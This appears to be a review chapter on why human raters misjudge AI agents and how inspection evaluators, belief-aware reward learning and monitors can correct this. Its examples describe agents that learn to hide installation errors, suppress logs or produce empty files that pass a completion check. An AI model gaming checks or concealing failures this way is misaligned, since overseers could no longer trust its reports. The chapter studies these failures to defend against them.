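An evaluator that inspects the finished work doesn't have to rely on what the agent chose to show. Lin, Chen and colleagues built an automated evaluator of this kind in *Verify by Doing* (November 2026). For one budget spreadsheet, its early checks covered only the labels and headings. After the system revised its procedure, the evaluator retrieved the cells with the expenses and revenue, which could show whether the totals were right.

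The system works on a task over three rounds. In each, an agent makes two attempts, and the evaluator checks them by using tools to inspect the files and the state of the applications. The system uses the findings to help select the best attempt and to suggest changes to how the agent works and how the evaluator checks attempts. A separate reviewer compares the old and new checks on the same attempts before the system adopts the new ones. The official benchmark scores stay hidden until the end.

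| Share of tasks passed | 600 office workflows | 97 banking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 22.3% | 35.1% |
| Best competing method without outside feedback | 33.7% | 45.4% |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0% | 49.5% |
| The same method without active inspection | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| A different method using official scores | 42.6% | 56.4% |

Active inspection added about three percentage points on each set of tasks, a modest gain given that repeated runs typically varied by about two points. The gap in the last row suggests that the evaluator still misses a good deal, although the difference in method accounts for some of it. Lin and colleagues found cases where the evaluator misinterpreted the evidence it had collected. They also used the same model for the agent and the evaluator, so the two may share some blind spots.

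These results concern finished work, not the accuracy of human ratings. A person could use the evaluator's findings in place of the agent's summary, but the experiments included no human raters.

The benefit of an inspection depends on what it covers. Zhao and colleagues gave their interface an automated manager that audits an agent's transcript and files, then sends the agent back to work if something is missing. For one small model, a single audit raised the completion rate from 44% to 78%. But a task counted as complete if the 15 requested files existed, and the scoring program didn't check whether their contents were correct. Training on that score alone could teach an agent to create plausible empty files.

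Direct inspection also takes computing time and access to the systems the agent used. The evaluator still needs a reliable record of the agent's actions to check anything the final state doesn't show.

### Learning from ratings with known errors

When raters can't get a better view, a learning system can try to account for what they believe. Suppose raters praise a robot hand that is only in front of a ball because they think it is holding the ball. A system that accounts for this belief can learn that they value holding the ball, rather than putting the hand in front of it.

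Lang and colleagues turned this idea into a learning method:

1. Start with a guess at the reward for each state of the environment, and add these rewards up to get the return of every possible run.
2. For each view, average those returns using the probabilities that the rater gives to the runs behind it.
3. Use the averages to predict which of two views the rater will prefer.
4. Adjust the rewards until the predictions match the rater's choices.
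5. Train the agent on the returns of the runs themselves, not on the averages.

Standard training leaves out the second step. In the NumPy example with 90% trust, it therefore assigns the clean log's 5.5 points to skipping the installation. The new method treats the 5.5 as an average of the scores for skipping and success, weighted 10% and 90%. With information from other runs, it can calculate that skipping is worth 1 point and success is worth 6.

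Lang and colleagues compared the two methods with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly:

| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief about a clean log | Standard method teaches | Belief-aware method teaches | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Try it and hide errors | Try it and hide errors | Try it and log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Try it and log errors | Skip it | Skip it |
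| NumPy | 50% | 90% silent success | Skip it | Install it quietly | Install it quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% silent success | Install it with long messages | Install it quietly | Install it quietly |

The belief-aware method found the best behaviour in three of the four cases, while the standard method found it in none. The belief-aware method did not make the ratings more accurate. In the last case, the rater still underestimated the agent by 2.25 points on average, but the agent no longer lost anything by working quietly.

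The experiment shows that the method can work when the rater's beliefs are known, but in practice those beliefs differ from person to person and are hard to specify. Lang and colleagues also describe the success in the second CUDA case as luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to guarantee it.

### When knowing the beliefs isn't enough

Different sets of values can produce the same ratings, even when the system knows what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity.

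In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages. Both runs are worth 11 points. Suppose the rater considers them equally likely and therefore gives the log 11 points. The system can't tell which of these explanations is right:

| Run behind the success log | True values | Another set that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded with errors logged | 11 | 1 |
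| Succeeded with errors suppressed | 11 | 21 |
| Average | 11 | 11 |

The difference affects what the agent learns. If the installation succeeds half the time, logging errors averages 3.5 points under the true values, and suppressing them averages 3. Under the other set of values, logging averages −1.5 and suppressing averages 8, so the agent will learn to suppress errors.

More comparisons of the same logs can't help, because both sets predict the same choices. In general, a return function G̃ fits the ratings as well as the true one, G, if

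G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ is a change that cancels out behind every view:

Σ B(trajectory | view) × G′(trajectory) = 0.

B is the rater belief, as before. In the table, G′ is −10 for the first run and +10 for the second. G′ must also be expressible as a sum of rewards for the states in each run. The ambiguity is the set of all changes that meet both conditions. In the NumPy example, only a change of zero meets both, so the ratings determine the returns up to a constant that doesn't affect the agent's behaviour.

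Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity. When more than one return function fits, the method can choose a bad one. In one of their examples, some of the functions that fit lead to worse behaviour than standard training does.

Better evidence can remove the ambiguity. If a few raters saw the installation command as well as the log, they could rate the two successful runs separately. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing expensive ratings of full runs with cheaper ratings of partial views, and letting people question the agent about facts they can't see. Questioning the agent requires a reliable way to find out what it knows.

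### Modelling what the rater notices

Lang and Forré replace probabilities over entire runs with a theory closer to how people think, in which a rater judges a run by its features, such as whether code is valid or contains a security flaw. A belief model describes which features each run has and which the rater believes it has. The score is the sum of the believed features, each multiplied by its value to the rater.

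In one example, people rate several pieces of code without noticing that one contains a security flaw. Their scores therefore don't show how much they dislike security flaws, and even a reward function that treats flaws as desirable would fit the scores.

If a rater misses a flaw in one piece of code but notices the same flaw in another, the second rating can be used to correct the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rater gives 2 points to valid code and −8 to valid code with a visible flaw, so the flaw is worth −10. A system that detects the flaw in the first piece of code can then lower its score from 2 to −8. The method can therefore work even when raters miss many flaws, as long as they sometimes notice each kind.

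Nobody has an exact list of the features a rater uses, so Lang and Forré introduce a weaker requirement called covering. One belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and rater scores that the other allows. For example, a rater might think of code only as more or less secure, while the evaluator's model has separate features for leaked passwords and unsafe database queries. The evaluator's model covers the rater's if security is a weighted sum of those two features, both in the code and in the rater's beliefs about it.

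A covering model with no ambiguity recovers the correct returns. But a more detailed model has more values to work out, so it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. Knowing something about the rater's preferences can reduce this ambiguity. In an example based on the robot hand, a hand moves around a grid of four squares to press a button, and the rater sees the grid only from below, where every run looks identical to its mirror image. The ratings would fit a reward function that rewards a press in one position and penalises its mirror image. Knowing that the rater doesn't care which way round the scene is rules out this function.

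Lang and Forré propose building a covering model in practice by using a large AI model's internal representations as the features. The AI model would process the full run to identify its actual features, and the rater's view of the run to estimate the features the rater believes it has. Software would learn weights that turn the believed features into the rater's scores, then apply the same weights to the actual features.

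It is difficult to make the AI model miss what the rater misses. Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. If missing information is the only problem, they suggest the simpler approach of training the reward model on exactly what raters saw and then applying it to full runs. A reward model that has learned from visible error messages might then penalise hidden ones too. The paper contains no experiments, so it does not test these proposals.

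*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* argues that hand-written belief models do not transfer to open-ended agent tasks. It instead trains a monitor to find deception in the full trajectory, and the agent loses reward when a separate verifier accepts the monitor's claim of deception.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The best remedy depends on why raters are wrong. Comparison groups in the evaluator's own study can help establish the reason. Training changes the agent's behaviour, so the evaluator needs to measure the error again after applying a remedy. The table combines the findings above with judgements about how they would apply to agents.

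| Cause of the error | Remedy to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raters overlook a gap | Remind them, or show a fixed field marked "not reported" | They also mark down complete reports |
| Raters notice a gap but don't know what it usually means | Tell them how often similar gaps hid a failure | The figure goes out of date as the agent changes |
| Raters can't combine the evidence | Ask what each outcome is worth and let software apply the measured probabilities | The form leaves out an important event |
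| Raters believe false claims | Check the final state and use records the agent can't edit | The checks miss some requirements |
| Raters score the run before its effects are clear | Delay the rating or simulate the consequences | One lucky outcome hides a missing precaution |
| The record is too long to read | Put the decisive facts first and link to the rest | Raters become more confident without becoming more accurate |
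| Raters don't realise the agent had other options | Show a few alternatives and their results | Whoever chooses the alternatives can bias them |
| Raters reward a pleasant manner or visible effort | Ask about success separately, after a check of the result | The overall score still rewards the display |
| Raters misjudge the agent's ability | Show them a representative set of its runs | The examples don't reflect the agent after training |
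| Raters can't get a better view | Model their beliefs when learning from their ratings | The belief model is wrong, or several sets of values fit |
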